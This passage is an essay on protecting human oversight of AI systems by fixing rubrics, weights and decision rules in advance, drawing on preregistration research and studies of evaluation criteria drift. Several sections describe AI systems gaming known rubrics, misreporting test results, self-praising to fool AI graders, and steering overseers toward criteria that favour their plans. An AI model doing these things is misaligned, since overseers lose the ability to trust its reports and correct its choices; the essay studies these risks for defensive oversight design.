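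Sometimes the people choosing the weights can't agree. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a new type of bullet, and opponents argued that it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should do, and asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on those qualities. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones. According to Dawes, the winning bullet was better at stopping an attacker than the standard bullet, and less likely to cause serious injury or endanger bystanders. Everyone could therefore prefer it to the standard bullet without agreeing on weights. Overseers in a similar dispute can calculate the verdict with each person's weights and keep arguing only if the verdicts differ.

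### The broken leg

Meehl also described the best-known case for ignoring a formula. Suppose a formula predicts very accurately whether a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should disregard the prediction, because the injury will keep the professor at home and broken legs are too rare for the formula to include.

Something similar could happen to the hospital. If the overseer learns that the company behind Plan A's database will close next month, Plan A's score of 7.0 no longer matters. The general reason for allowing exceptions is that people often have information that an algorithm's data don't contain (*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, 2024).

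People often make exceptions to a rule without good reason. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When overriding, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen their exceptions at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports suggestive evidence from 62 judges that the successful ones are better at identifying which additional information is relevant. An organisation can't easily tell in advance which kind of overseer it has.

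These findings may overstate the danger of overriding a rubric. A bail algorithm predicts an outcome from many earlier cases, whereas a few people may have chosen the hospital's weights in an afternoon, so an overseer who disagrees with the total is more likely to be right than a judge who disagrees with the algorithm. But nobody was inventing exceptions for the bail judges, and an AI system seeking approval for Plan B can come up with a special circumstance every time.

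The decision rule can therefore define a broken leg. It should be a specific fact that someone can verify without relying on the AI system, that no criterion already covers, and that would decide the matter by itself. The database company's closure qualifies. "Staff are unusually enthusiastic about Plan B" doesn't, because enthusiasm wouldn't justify choosing a plan that nobody can undo. A belief that the budget deserves more weight doesn't qualify because acting on it would change the weights, and any such change needs approval.

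Dawes also argues that it can be unfair to admit a student with a low score because of a special talent, since the university then turns away someone with a higher score who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. An overseer who finds an unexpected merit in Plan B should likewise check Plan A for one, especially if the AI system mentioned only Plan B's.

Allowing exceptions only when they stop a plan can still cause harm, although delay usually does less harm than a mistake nobody can undo. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and more people were detained as a result.

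### When values don't trade at fixed rates

Some people object to any weighted sum. They may think that no saving could justify exposing patients' records, or that an extra point of reversibility matters more when a plan has very little of it. They may also doubt that any exchange rate between money and a nurse's time is correct.

Minimum scores address the first concern, since the hospital never has to decide how much privacy to trade for other benefits. The overseer can address much of the second through the descriptions of each score. If cutting recovery time from a day to an hour matters far more than cutting it from an hour to a minute, the overseer can give the first improvement more points. The fixed weight then applies to points of about equal value.

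Criteria that affect each other's importance are harder to handle. Mistakes matter less when staff can undo them, so a low correctness score should count less against a highly reversible plan. A weighted sum can't express this interaction, but it can come close. In the ellipse experiment, the true values came from multiplying the ellipses' features in pairs, yet an equally weighted sum correlated with them at 0.97. Sums work well as long as more of each quality is always better. When an interaction is important enough to decide a case, the overseer can write it into the rule, for example by requiring a correctness score of at least 8 when reversibility scores below 5.

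The doubt about exchange rates is more fundamental, and no formula removes it, but an overseer who refuses to set weights still has to trade one criterion against another. Choosing Plan A means deciding that five points of reversibility are worth more than three of cost and four of clarity, even if nobody writes that down. A critic could reply that the decision needn't bind the overseer in the next case. That is a respectable view of how people should handle conflicting values, but it lets an AI system argue for a new exchange rate with every plan.

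An overseer who finds a single weight artificial can commit to a range instead. Suppose the hospital is sure only that reversibility deserves between 25% and 35%, with the weight on cost adjusted to keep the total the same. Plan A's lead then varies from 0.1 to 0.9, so it wins across the whole range. If the range started at 20%, Plan B would win by 0.3 at the lower end. Under the rule, a second person could then make the decision, because the hospital's values don't determine which plan is better.

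## Recording the commitment so that later changes show

The hospital's weights and decision rule bind an overseer only if someone can find out later what they were. The same is true of scientists' research plans, and many scientists now file each plan where they can't change it unnoticed.

### The problem that preregistration addresses

Suppose a researcher tests 20 colours of jelly bean separately for a link to acne, an example that Rubin (2020) discusses in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* If no colour is linked to acne, each test at the conventional 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are also independent, the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false positive. If the researcher then reports only a positive result for green beans, readers see a result that seems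 to have had only a 5% chance of arising by luck.

Readers can correct for the other 19 tests only if they know about them. If they require each test to pass at 0.05/20, or 0.25%, the overall chance of a false positive falls back to about 5%.

A researcher can get into this trouble without running 20 tests or meaning to deceive anyone. After looking at the data, the researcher may think it sensible to leave out the participants who skipped a question, or to measure acne after eight weeks instead of four. Each choice is defensible, but the researcher may prefer it only because the result came out well. Scientists call this p-hacking, after the *p*-value they use to judge whether a result is statistically significant. They call it HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known", when someone presents a hypothesis invented afterwards as if it had come first.

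Choosing among criteria works the same way. Suppose an unremarkable plan has a 10% chance of looking excellent on any one quality, and an overseer could be persuaded that any of ten qualities matters most. If the qualities are independent, the plan has a 65% chance of looking excellent on at least one. In practice the qualities overlap, so the chance would be lower. But an AI system can search for the quality on which the plan looks best and open its argument with that one. The overseer, like the reader who hears only about green jelly beans, may not realise that it searched.

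Preregistration makes the search visible. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Before collecting data, the researchers write down their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis.
2. They upload the plan to a registry such as the Open Science Framework, which adds the time and keeps a copy that nobody can edit.
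3. They collect the data and carry out the planned analysis.
4. They report the results and explain any deviations.
5. Reviewers and readers compare the report with the plan.

A registered report is a stricter form of preregistration. A journal sends the plan to reviewers before the study begins. If they approve it, the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

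### Does registration change what researchers report?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 of them found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the main result a trial is designed to measure. All 25 trials published later had been registered, and only 2 of them found a significant benefit on that measure.

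Twelve of those 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome afterwards, almost half could have reported a success, not far below the earlier rate of 57%.

This is still a before-and-after comparison, and Kaplan and Irvin say it can't establish cause. Ordinary heart care was improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. About half of the earlier trials had a bodily measurement such as blood pressure or artery width as their main outcome, compared with 4 of the later ones, and it is easier to lower someone's blood pressure than to prevent a death. This difference doesn't explain the drop, because success also fell among the trials that measured illness or death, from 7 of 14 before 2000 to 1 of 21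 afterwards, by a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list.

A bigger problem is that the study counts trials as registered if they registered before publication. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, so some may have registered years after they started. The study therefore can't show what happens when researchers fix their outcomes before they have any data.

Other researchers have compared registered and unregistered studies from the same period. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) covers registered reports in psychology. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) excludes registered reports and matches 193 ordinary preregistered psychology studies with 193 that were not preregistered, on related topics. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,006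 sports science papers. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) covers a registry for research on psychic abilities (parapsychology), whose managers review each plan before accepting it.

| Comparison | Who reviews the plan beforehand | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Journal reviewers | 44% | 96% |
| Wiseman and Watt | Registry managers | 16% | 46.6% |
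| Bennett and colleagues | Usually nobody | 45.5% | 56.7% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Usually nobody | 69% | 68% |

The gaps are largest where someone scrutinised the plan. Parapsychology is a useful test because, if psychic abilities don't exist, only about 5% of hypotheses should succeed by chance. A success rate of 46.6% suggests a lot of p-hacking or selective publication, and a rate of 16% is better but still too high.

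Scrutiny may not explain the whole 52-point gap. Journals publish registered reports even when the hypothesis fails, but they often reject ordinary studies with negative results, so part of the gap comes from what gets published rather than from how researchers behave. The same is true of the parapsychology registry, which posts results that no journal has published. Researchers may also choose to register the ideas they are least sure of.

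Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined registration and detailed planning separately, using 15,992 test results from 314 economics articles about randomised experiments. Economists can register an experiment with little more than a general description, or they can attach a full analysis plan that states which hypotheses they will test and how. If researchers adjust their analyses until the results become significant, unusually many results should be barely significant and unusually few should narrowly miss significance. Brodeur and colleagues therefore calculated the share of significant results in a narrow band around the 5% threshold.

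Registration alone made no detectable difference, but among registered experiments, the share was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers had attached a full plan. Significant results also seemed to have less of an advantage in getting published when there was a full plan. Brodeur and colleagues estimate that they were 1.38 times as likely as other results to be published with a full plan, and 2.09 times as likely without one.

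None of these studies assigned researchers at random to register, so the results may reflect careful researchers writing fuller plans. The child care experiment, in which some participants had to endorse a research method before seeing results, is better evidence that commitment itself changes judgement. The registration studies give some reason to think a detailed commitment works better than a bare one, and that it helps if another person reads it first.

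### When researchers break their plans without saying so

A plan can restrain people only if someone compares it with what happened. In medicine, reporting different outcomes from the ones in the plan is called outcome switching. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 and found discrepancies in 58 of them. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new.

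Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correct if the researchers had declared the change, so these figures include only undeclared changes. They sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

Psychology and sports science have similar problems. Earlier research that Bennett and colleagues cite found that 52% of preregistered psychology studies omitted a hypothesis from their plan and 57% added one. Of the 134 preregistered papers in Bennett and colleagues' own sample that stated a hypothesis, 93 stated one that differed from the registered hypothesis or was missing from the registration. Leaving the hypothesis out of the registration is a different kind of failure, because the researchers never committed to one.

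Reviewers seldom notice when a trial departs from its registered plan. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 34.3% of surveyed reviewers for medical journals said they had looked at a trial's registry entry in the past two years. Checking a trial against its entry is tedious, and took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial.

Even researchers who study the reliability of science have wrongly claimed preregistration. In 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper reporting that psychologists could make new findings that other teams would usually replicate. The journal retracted it in September 2024, after an investigation that began with a critique by two other researchers (Jessica, 2024, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, a post on a statistics blog). The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication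 science* (2024), says that the paper claimed preregistration for measures and analyses that lacked it, and that the researchers selected outcomes and analyses "with knowledge of the data". An overseer's statement that "we fixed the criteria in advance" could be misleading in the same way if the record included the criteria but not their weights.

Rubin doubts that such records are necessary. He distinguishes historical transparency, which shows how a study differs from its original plan, from contemporary transparency, which shows how its conclusions would change under other reasonable approaches. He argues that if researchers share their data, explain their choices and report what happens under the alternatives, it doesn't matter what they first intended. In his view, the quality of the reasons for an analysis matters more than whether it was planned.

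This is often right. If Plan A beats Plan B under every weighting that anyone at the hospital would defend, nobody needs to know which one the overseer had in mind. The record matters when reasonable weightings lead to different verdicts. In those cases, Rubin would have readers assess the reasons for the chosen weights. But an AI system can write a good case for many weightings, so a good case is weak evidence that the overseer would have chosen those weights without seeing it.

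### What the overseer should write down

For the choice between database plans, the overseer would complete a record like this before seeing any plan.

| Part of the record | Too vague | Specific enough |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "Review of the database move" | Choose one of the AI system's plans, or none, for moving all patient records |
| Criteria | "Reversibility will matter" | Version 3 of the rubric, attached, with a description of each score |
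| Weights | "Correctness comes first" | Correctness 0.4, reversibility 0.3, cost 0.2, clarity 0.1 |
| Decision rule | "The better plan wins" | The highest total wins among plans that score at least 5 for reversibility, and the more reversible plan wins if totals are within 0.8 |
| Missing information | "Use judgement" | No verdict until the missing score arrives, unless it couldn't change the result |
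| Evidence | "Relevant documents" | Test results, restoration log and supplier's quote, all read before the system's recommendation |
| Earlier exposure | Left blank | The overseer has read one progress message, which named a supplier |
| Exceptions | "Unusual circumstances" | A decisive fact outside the criteria that a colleague has confirmed without relying on the system |

The overseer can test the record by giving it to a colleague along with some invented scores. If the colleague reaches a different verdict, or can't reach one, the rule needs more detail. The rule should also make clear in advance what would count as breaking it. A promise to "take reversibility seriously" is too vague for anyone to show that an overseer broke it. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* makes the same point about predictions, which count for more when they are specific enough to fail.

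The record also needs space for deviations. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a 2026 plan for a study of attitudes to AI in facial surgery, commits its researchers to a table that lists, for each deviation, the original decision, the change, the reason for it and the result under the original plan. The last entry is the most useful because it shows whether the deviation altered the outcome. Suppose the overseer of the booking system moves five percentage points of weight from reversibility to time saved because the reception desk is short of staff. The table would show that the agent's change passes with a total of 7.0 under the new weights and would have failed with 6.7 under the original ones.

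Sometimes the fourth entry shows that a departure made little difference. Van den Akker and colleagues departed from their own registration by leaving out hypotheses that predicted no effect. They reported the comparison with and without those hypotheses, and the results were almost the same.

Some AI researchers already keep records of this kind. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether language models leave out important medical information, includes a table that lists each registered analysis beside the one the researchers actually ran. The plan excluded pilot data, but 540 of the 785 scores from one type of evaluation came from a pilot. Readers can allow for this large departure only because the table discloses it. One of the plans for *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, gave a figure as minus one half instead of plus one half. The researchers left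 the plan unchanged and reported the error separately.

Disclosing a deviation doesn't make it a good idea. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 83% of experimental economists accepted deviations that researchers disclose, but they disagreed about how far researchers could deviate.

### Proving when the commitment was made

The date on a file proves little if the overseer can change the computer's clock. A version control system stores every revision of a document, but the author's own computer usually supplies the dates there too. A date is more convincing when it comes from a system that the overseer doesn't control, such as a public registry or a colleague's inbox.

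An overseer who wants to keep the record private can use a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Changing even a comma changes the code. The overseer sends the code to a colleague, keeps the document, and reveals it after the verdict so that anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. But an overseer could send codes for three different rubrics and later reveal only the one that suits the outcome, so the colleague should either accept only one code per decision or insist on seeing the document behind every code afterwards.

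A simpler option is to give the whole record to a custodian who gains nothing from the verdict. The parapsychology registry is a good model. Only its managers can edit the public site, and researchers can't change or withdraw a plan once testing has started. The managers also check submissions for gaps and ambiguities, and they have reported that almost every one needed revision. At the hospital, the custodian could be a member of the quality team. The AI system shouldn't be able to edit the custodian's records, or to read them if the criteria are secret.

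A reliable date shows that the record existed at 9:40, but it doesn't show whether the overseer had already read the plans at 8:00. Pick and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can file a "preregistration" after analysing their data, although this takes deliberate dishonesty. This is hard to rule out in science because researchers usually hold their own data. The hospital can do better by having the custodian hold the AI system's output.

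| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:10 | The AI system submits its plans to a folder that the overseer can't open |
| 09:40 | The overseer files the record |
| 09:55 | The custodian checks that it is complete, locks it and releases the plans without the recommendation |
| 11:30 | The overseer files the scores and the provisional verdict |
| 11:35 | The custodian releases the system's recommendation |
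| 12:15 | The overseer files the final verdict and any deviations |

The log would also show whether the recommendation changed the overseer's verdict, because the overseer has recorded one before and one after seeing it. It can't show what the overseer had already heard from a colleague who had seen Plan B, so the overseer still has to declare any earlier exposure honestly.

Finally, someone has to compare the records with the verdicts for some of the decisions. If the hospital audits a random tenth of its decisions, and an overseer breaks the rules in 20 of them, there is an 88% chance that at least one of those 20 will be audited. The audits should include reviews that were abandoned halfway, since an overseer might drop a review that was heading for an answer they didn't want and start again with a new rubric.

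AI could make the audits less work. Cummins and colleagues built RegCheck, a tool that compares a study's registration with the finished paper. The user chooses what to compare, such as sample size or primary outcome. The tool finds the relevant passages in both documents, and a language model classifies each item as a deviation, no deviation or too little evidence to tell. It normally handles each item separately so that one mistake doesn't affect the next, and it quotes the passages so that a person can check the result.

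In an invented example, the tool detects that a diabetes trial has raised the minimum kidney function for taking part from 30 to 45 millilitres a minute, a change a tired reader could easily miss. It also flags a trial that stopped early because too few patients joined, but an expert decides whether that matters. Cummins and colleagues are still evaluating the tool. A hospital that tried something similar should use a different model from the one whose work is under review, and have a person read the passages behind every reported deviation and a sample of the rest.

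### Should the AI system see the criteria first?

The custodian needs the full record before the overseers see the AI system's arguments, but the AI system may not need it. The best precedent for telling the AI system the criteria is public procurement, in which governments normally tell bidders how they will choose between them. The European Union's 2014 procurement directive generally requires authorities to publish their criteria and the relative weights, though they may state a weight as a range.

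One reason to disclose the criteria is that bidders, including AI systems, can't offer what the buyer wants if they don't know what it is. An agent that knows the hospital needs to restore the old database within an hour can design for that from the start, whereas one that has to guess may produce an elegant plan that fails on its first minimum score. Secrecy would then have wasted everyone's time without protecting the hospital, because a plan designed to meet its needs is what it wanted.

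Publishing the criteria also lets losing bidders check that the buyer kept to them. This reason applies less well to AI oversight. An AI system could complain that the overseer had misapplied a weight, but the complaint would be another argument from the AI, and the procedure is meant to limit the influence of those arguments. The custodian and the auditors are better placed to check that the overseer kept to the criteria.

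The argument for keeping the criteria secret is that a system can aim at the criteria instead of what they are meant to measure. Suppose the agent learns that a restoration time of more than an hour scores at most a 3. It could build a faster recovery process, or it could run its trial on a small sample of the records and report 59 minutes. Bidders have the same incentive, but a company that misleads a government risks penalties and damage to its reputation, and an AI system has no comparable stake. Disclosure also lets the agent tailor its argument by describing every feature in the rubric's own words and giving the most space to the criteria with the most weight.

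A rubric is hard to keep secret when an organisation uses it repeatedly. If the hospital returns each plan with its scores and total, a developer can usually work out four weights exactly from three plans, because each plan supplies one equation and the weights must add up to 1. Approvals and rejections alone reveal less, but a model trained on enough of them will still learn the hospital's preferences.

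A sensible compromise is to disclose what the work must achieve but not how the overseer will check it. Schools do much the same when they publish a syllabus but not the exam questions. The hospital would tell the agent the criteria, the minimum scores and any failure that rules a plan out. It wouldn't reveal which three claims the overseer will verify or which day's bookings technicians will use to test recovery. If the agent isn't told which records the technicians will restore, its best strategy is to make restoration work for all of them.

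It is less clear whether an agent should see the weights. An agent that has to trade recovery time against cost needs some idea of how much each matters, or it will use its own weights. Rough weights, such as "reversibility matters somewhat more than cost", may be enough, while the custodian holds the exact figures. An agent that is only fixing a display fault has few trade-offs to make and little need for the weights.

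An agent that knows the criteria before it starts work can use them to improve the plan, but once the plan is finished, it can use them only to improve the description. The hospital could therefore give the criteria to the agent that designs the plan, then have a separate session without access to the rubric answer the overseer's fixed questions about the result. The answers might still be persuasive, but their writer would not have been told which points were worth the most.

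Even if the hospital withholds some information from the AI system, it should still deposit that information with the custodian beforehand and publish it to those affected afterwards. Clinical trial registries similarly allow delayed publication of scientifically or commercially sensitive plans, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. A nurse who asks why the hospital chose Plan A can then see the rule that decided it and when the custodian locked the record.

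## What evaluators learn about their criteria from seeing outputs

Once the custodian locks the record at 9:55, the hospital also can't add anything the overseer forgot. The strongest argument against fixing everything in advance is that people often can't say what they want until they see something that falls short of it. Sadler made this point about students' work, and researchers have since observed the same thing with AI outputs.

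### Grading a hundred tweets

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* after watching nine software practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. An AI model suggests criteria, the developer edits them, and the model writes several possible checks for each. Meanwhile the developer marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

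The practitioners worked with 100 tweets. A language model had to pick out up to three well-known names from each tweet, describe each in a sentence and leave out hashtags. The practitioners needed criteria to mark its answers, but they also worked out their criteria by marking. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Several changed earlier marks.

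The ambiguity in the rule about hashtags became apparent only when participants saw how the model handled "#Nike". One wanted the model to ignore Nike altogether, while another accepted the company's name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which searched only for the symbol and so agreed with only the second participant's grades. Either participant could have written a clearer rule beforehand only if they had thought of this case.

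Another change is harder to interpret. Two participants at first failed any answer that included anything other than proper nouns. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that *most* of the items be proper nouns. They may have realised that the first rule was too strict, or they may have lowered the standard to what the model could manage. The same two explanations are possible when an overseer lowers the hospital's approval threshold from 7 to 6.5 after reading a plan.

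Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine criteria before judging outputs. They also doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting them to the model's behaviour. These are strong conclusions to draw from nine people who had at most 40 minutes each. They did not test whether the later criteria were better than the earlier ones, and they had no comparison group that spent the same time thinking about criteria without seeing answers. Still, the modest version of the claim is hard to dispute, since no one can foresee every case like "#Nike". The more important questions are how much people miss and whether what they add afterwards is an improvement.

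A changed rating may also be noise rather than a change in the evaluator's standards. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 scientists rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, with one identical idea in both. The scientists' overall ratings of that idea were only moderately consistent (intraclass correlation 0.59). One person's rating would have had to change by about 4.4 points on a 0-to-10 scale to be confidently distinguished from ordinary inconsistency. The average rose by 0.44 points, which could be due to chance, and the weights the scientists implicitly gave to eight criteria didn't change significantly. Because the researchers supplied the criteria, the study couldn't show whether people discover new ones.

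### Do criteria drawn from outputs work better?

The best evidence that seeing outputs helps evaluators learn about their criteria comes from AI training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model using human-written rubrics for each question. In another version of the training, a second AI model repeatedly compared the trained model's latest answers with those from an earlier copy, and turned differences that the rubric didn't cover into about eight extra criteria per question.

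Rezaei and colleagues then tested both versions on new questions, using only human-written criteria so that the version with extra criteria had no built-in advantage. That version scored 63.2 on general questions, against 61.0 for the other version, and 41.5 against 39.2 on scientific and mathematical ones. On AlpacaEval, a public benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers, its win rate was 55.0% against 46.4%. Much of this gain may reflect longer answers, because the win rates were 30.4% and 28.0% after the benchmark adjusted for length.

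How the second model found the criteria also mattered. The win rate on AlpacaEval was only 48.1% when the model looked at one answer at a time instead of comparing two. Comparing answers also shows what one has and the other lacks. An overseer who learns about quality from a single plan is at a disadvantage because they miss these differences.

Rubrics that people write in advance tend to describe good answers more fully than bad ones. In earlier research that Rezaei and colleagues cite, models in training learned to praise their own answers, for example by announcing that the advice they were about to give was the most relevant. AI graders often accepted these claims. Hardly anyone writing a rubric for a chemistry question would think to penalise this. Fixed criteria are supposed to protect overseers from self-promoting outputs, but in this case researchers learned what to guard against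 by looking at outputs.

These gains may not carry over fully to a hospital. A fixed rubric goes out of date faster in training than it would for a single decision, because a model in training changes constantly and exploits whatever the rubric misses. An AI model also wrote the new criteria, without the deadline or the wish to approve a particular plan that hospital staff might have.

Adding criteria also has a drawback. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that uses experts' inline comments to refine rubrics. According to an AI judge, the refined rubrics covered more of the important criteria in five of six fields and no fewer in the sixth. On average, they also contained slightly more criteria that were excessive or inappropriate.

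### What experts wrote before and after

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, provides the most detailed comparison of people's criteria before and after seeing AI outputs. The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian's or tutor's help. Each read three requests to an AI model, such as a request for weight-loss advice or for a hint on an algebra problem. For each request, they spent about 10 minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then read three AI-written answers and spent about 15 minutes adding or revising criteria. Five language models did the same task.

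Before seeing any answers, the experts based their criteria on professional standards. Dietitians set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein, and teachers named the solution methods a hint should mention. Lay people cared more about cost, plain language and layout. The language models' criteria mostly restated the request.

The researchers sorted the criteria by topic and counted them. In the table below, "presentation" combines their counts for understandability, visual formatting and tone. Each figure is an average per person or model, and the "after" columns include only criteria that participants added or revised at that stage.

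| Who wrote the criteria | All topics, before | Presentation, before | All topics, after | Presentation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 22.4 | 0.4 | 25.6 | 6.6 |
| Maths teachers | 14.4 | 1.0 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| Lay people, nutrition | 19.2 | 2.4 | 14.0 | 3.8 |
| Lay people, maths | 13.4 | 1.8 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| AI models, nutrition | 27.2 | 1.8 | 23.4 | 0.8 |
| AI models, maths | 25.8 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 1.8 |

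Presentation accounted for 2% of the criteria the dietitians wrote before reading the answers and 26% of those they wrote or revised afterwards. Their criteria about asking the patient follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6, and those about personalising the advice from 2.2 to 1.0. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that concrete answers may have narrowed people's focus. The dietitians may also have seen no reason to change criteria they had already written.

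More attention to presentation can be justified. Patients can't follow advice they don't understand, yet the dietitians had written nothing about understandability until they read the answers. How many of these additions corrected an oversight, and how many only described what was on the screen, can't be determined from the counts.

The study has other limits. Each row of the table represents only five people or models, and researchers used their judgement to sort criteria into topics. As with EvalGen, no group spent the extra 15 minutes thinking without reading answers. Nobody tested whether the later criteria produced more reliable scores. The study also didn't test answers written to win approval. If ordinary advice can draw experts' attention to its layout, a plan written to argue for its own approval could probably influence them more.

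### A missed danger and an appealing opening

In the weight-loss task, one dietitian added a criterion after seeing an AI answer that recommended diets she considered potentially harmful. The new criterion ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling, which alternates high and low carbohydrate intake. She recognised the danger from her training but hadn't written it down before she saw the answer.

In the other case, an AI answer began by saying that a food product was a poor choice for the user. A dietitian then added a criterion that an answer should say "right away" whether a product is an ideal choice. This may be good advice, since busy readers like to know the conclusion first, but the idea came from a feature that one answer happened to have. The dietitian might have required a friendly opening question if that answer had started with one.

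The first criterion counts against the answer that prompted it, while the second counts in its favour. An AI system optimising for approval has an incentive to encourage additions of the second kind. For instance, it could open its plan with a neat timeline so that the overseer starts to see a timeline as essential.

The same material can also lead evaluators in opposite directions. After reading the nutrition answers, one AI model added a criterion requiring responses to explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a measure of how quickly foods raise blood sugar. A dietitian wrote that the answer shouldn't use the term "glycaemic index". Szymanski and colleagues found that language models tended to turn whatever an answer contained into a requirement, whereas people also responded to errors and omissions. They compare the models' behaviour to overfitting, in which a system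 learns the quirks of its examples instead of a general pattern, and ask how much of people's criteria drift is also overfitting.

### Building the rubric from examples upward

If people discover their criteria by looking at examples, perhaps a rubric should start from examples. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a system that does this. An AI model compares pairs of records, such as two patients' symptoms, and gives reasons for ranking one above the other. Attune groups those reasons into criteria and assigns scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. It then writes rules describing what the records at each score have in common. Users can edit the criteria and rules, correct individual scores or ask for a different spread of scores.

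Chopra and colleagues measured how often the system gave exactly the same score as human experts. They compared the system with an AI judge that had the same information and automatically optimised instructions. They ran both methods with and without the scoring guidelines that came with each set of records.

| Records | AI judge, no guidelines | Attune, no guidelines | AI judge, guidelines | Attune, guidelines |
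|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 simulated emergency patients | 36% | 60% | 78% | 86% |
| 500 student essays | 12% | 18% | 41% | 58% |
| 500 product search results | 54% | 56% | 56% | 62% |

Attune did better than the AI judge whenever both had the same information. But examples alone were a poor substitute for written guidelines. The AI judge with guidelines beat Attune without them by 18 points on patients and 23 on essays, and matched it on products. Part of this advantage may exist because the experts whose scores counted as correct had probably followed those guidelines or similar ones. Attune got its best results on patients by combining the guidelines with criteria it had found in the records, which is encouraging for an overseer who wants to use both.

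Eight specialists in medicine, law, education and AI evaluation also tried Attune. Five added one or two criteria, and five deleted between one and three. An emergency surgeon added the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children. Another participant deleted a criterion because it applied to only one lease agreement. Participants rarely returned to the list once they had checked it, which doesn't fit well with the idea that criteria never settle. However, they kept adjusting how the criteria affected scores. One asked for less weight on the number of examples in an essay and more on persuasive reasoning. On average, participants rated both the quality of the scores and their sense of control at 4 out of 5, but they had no other system to compare it with.

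Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that Attune can find only qualities that the records display, so its list may be incomplete. Some users added a criterion of their own, saw that no record met it, and too readily took this as a sign that Attune had already found everything relevant. Chopra and colleagues also warn that the AI model's reasons may not be the real causes of its judgements.

The most important quality may be one that every output lacks. Suppose a hospital compares ten versions of a new booking form, all of which leave out the field for interpreters. The comparisons would reveal differences in speed, layout and error messages, but not the missing field. A nurse who had listed what patients need before seeing the forms would be much more likely to notice the omission. An overseer should therefore draft criteria before looking at examples, even if the examples will improve the draft.

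### Practise first, then freeze

Overseers can develop the rubric on practice outputs and fix it before they see the output they will judge. This gives them much of the benefit of seeing outputs without letting the one under review shape the criteria.

NCES, the US government's centre for education statistics, does something similar for the national school assessment. Its staff write scoring guides based on what the test is meant to measure, then identify mismatches between the answers they expected and those students gave in a pilot. For each question, NCES provides 200 sample answers, and a committee of teachers and subject specialists uses some of them to refine the final guide before scoring begins. The guides can still change during scoring, though refinements are much rarer in the actual assessment than in the pilot, where they are common.

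After drafting their rubric, the hospital's nurse and technician would read a set of earlier software changes, preferably from several AI systems and including some that went badly. Rezaei and colleagues' results suggest that reading the changes in pairs would help. It would also help to write down which change prompted each new criterion. If a criterion came from something attractive in one change, they could ask whether the others are worse without it.

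The nurse and technician should first see the practice changes without the agents' explanations. An agent that has praised its own speed in 20 earlier submissions could persuade the hospital to give speed too much weight, and freezing the rubric would then make the error permanent. They can read a few explanations later if the rubric must also cover them.

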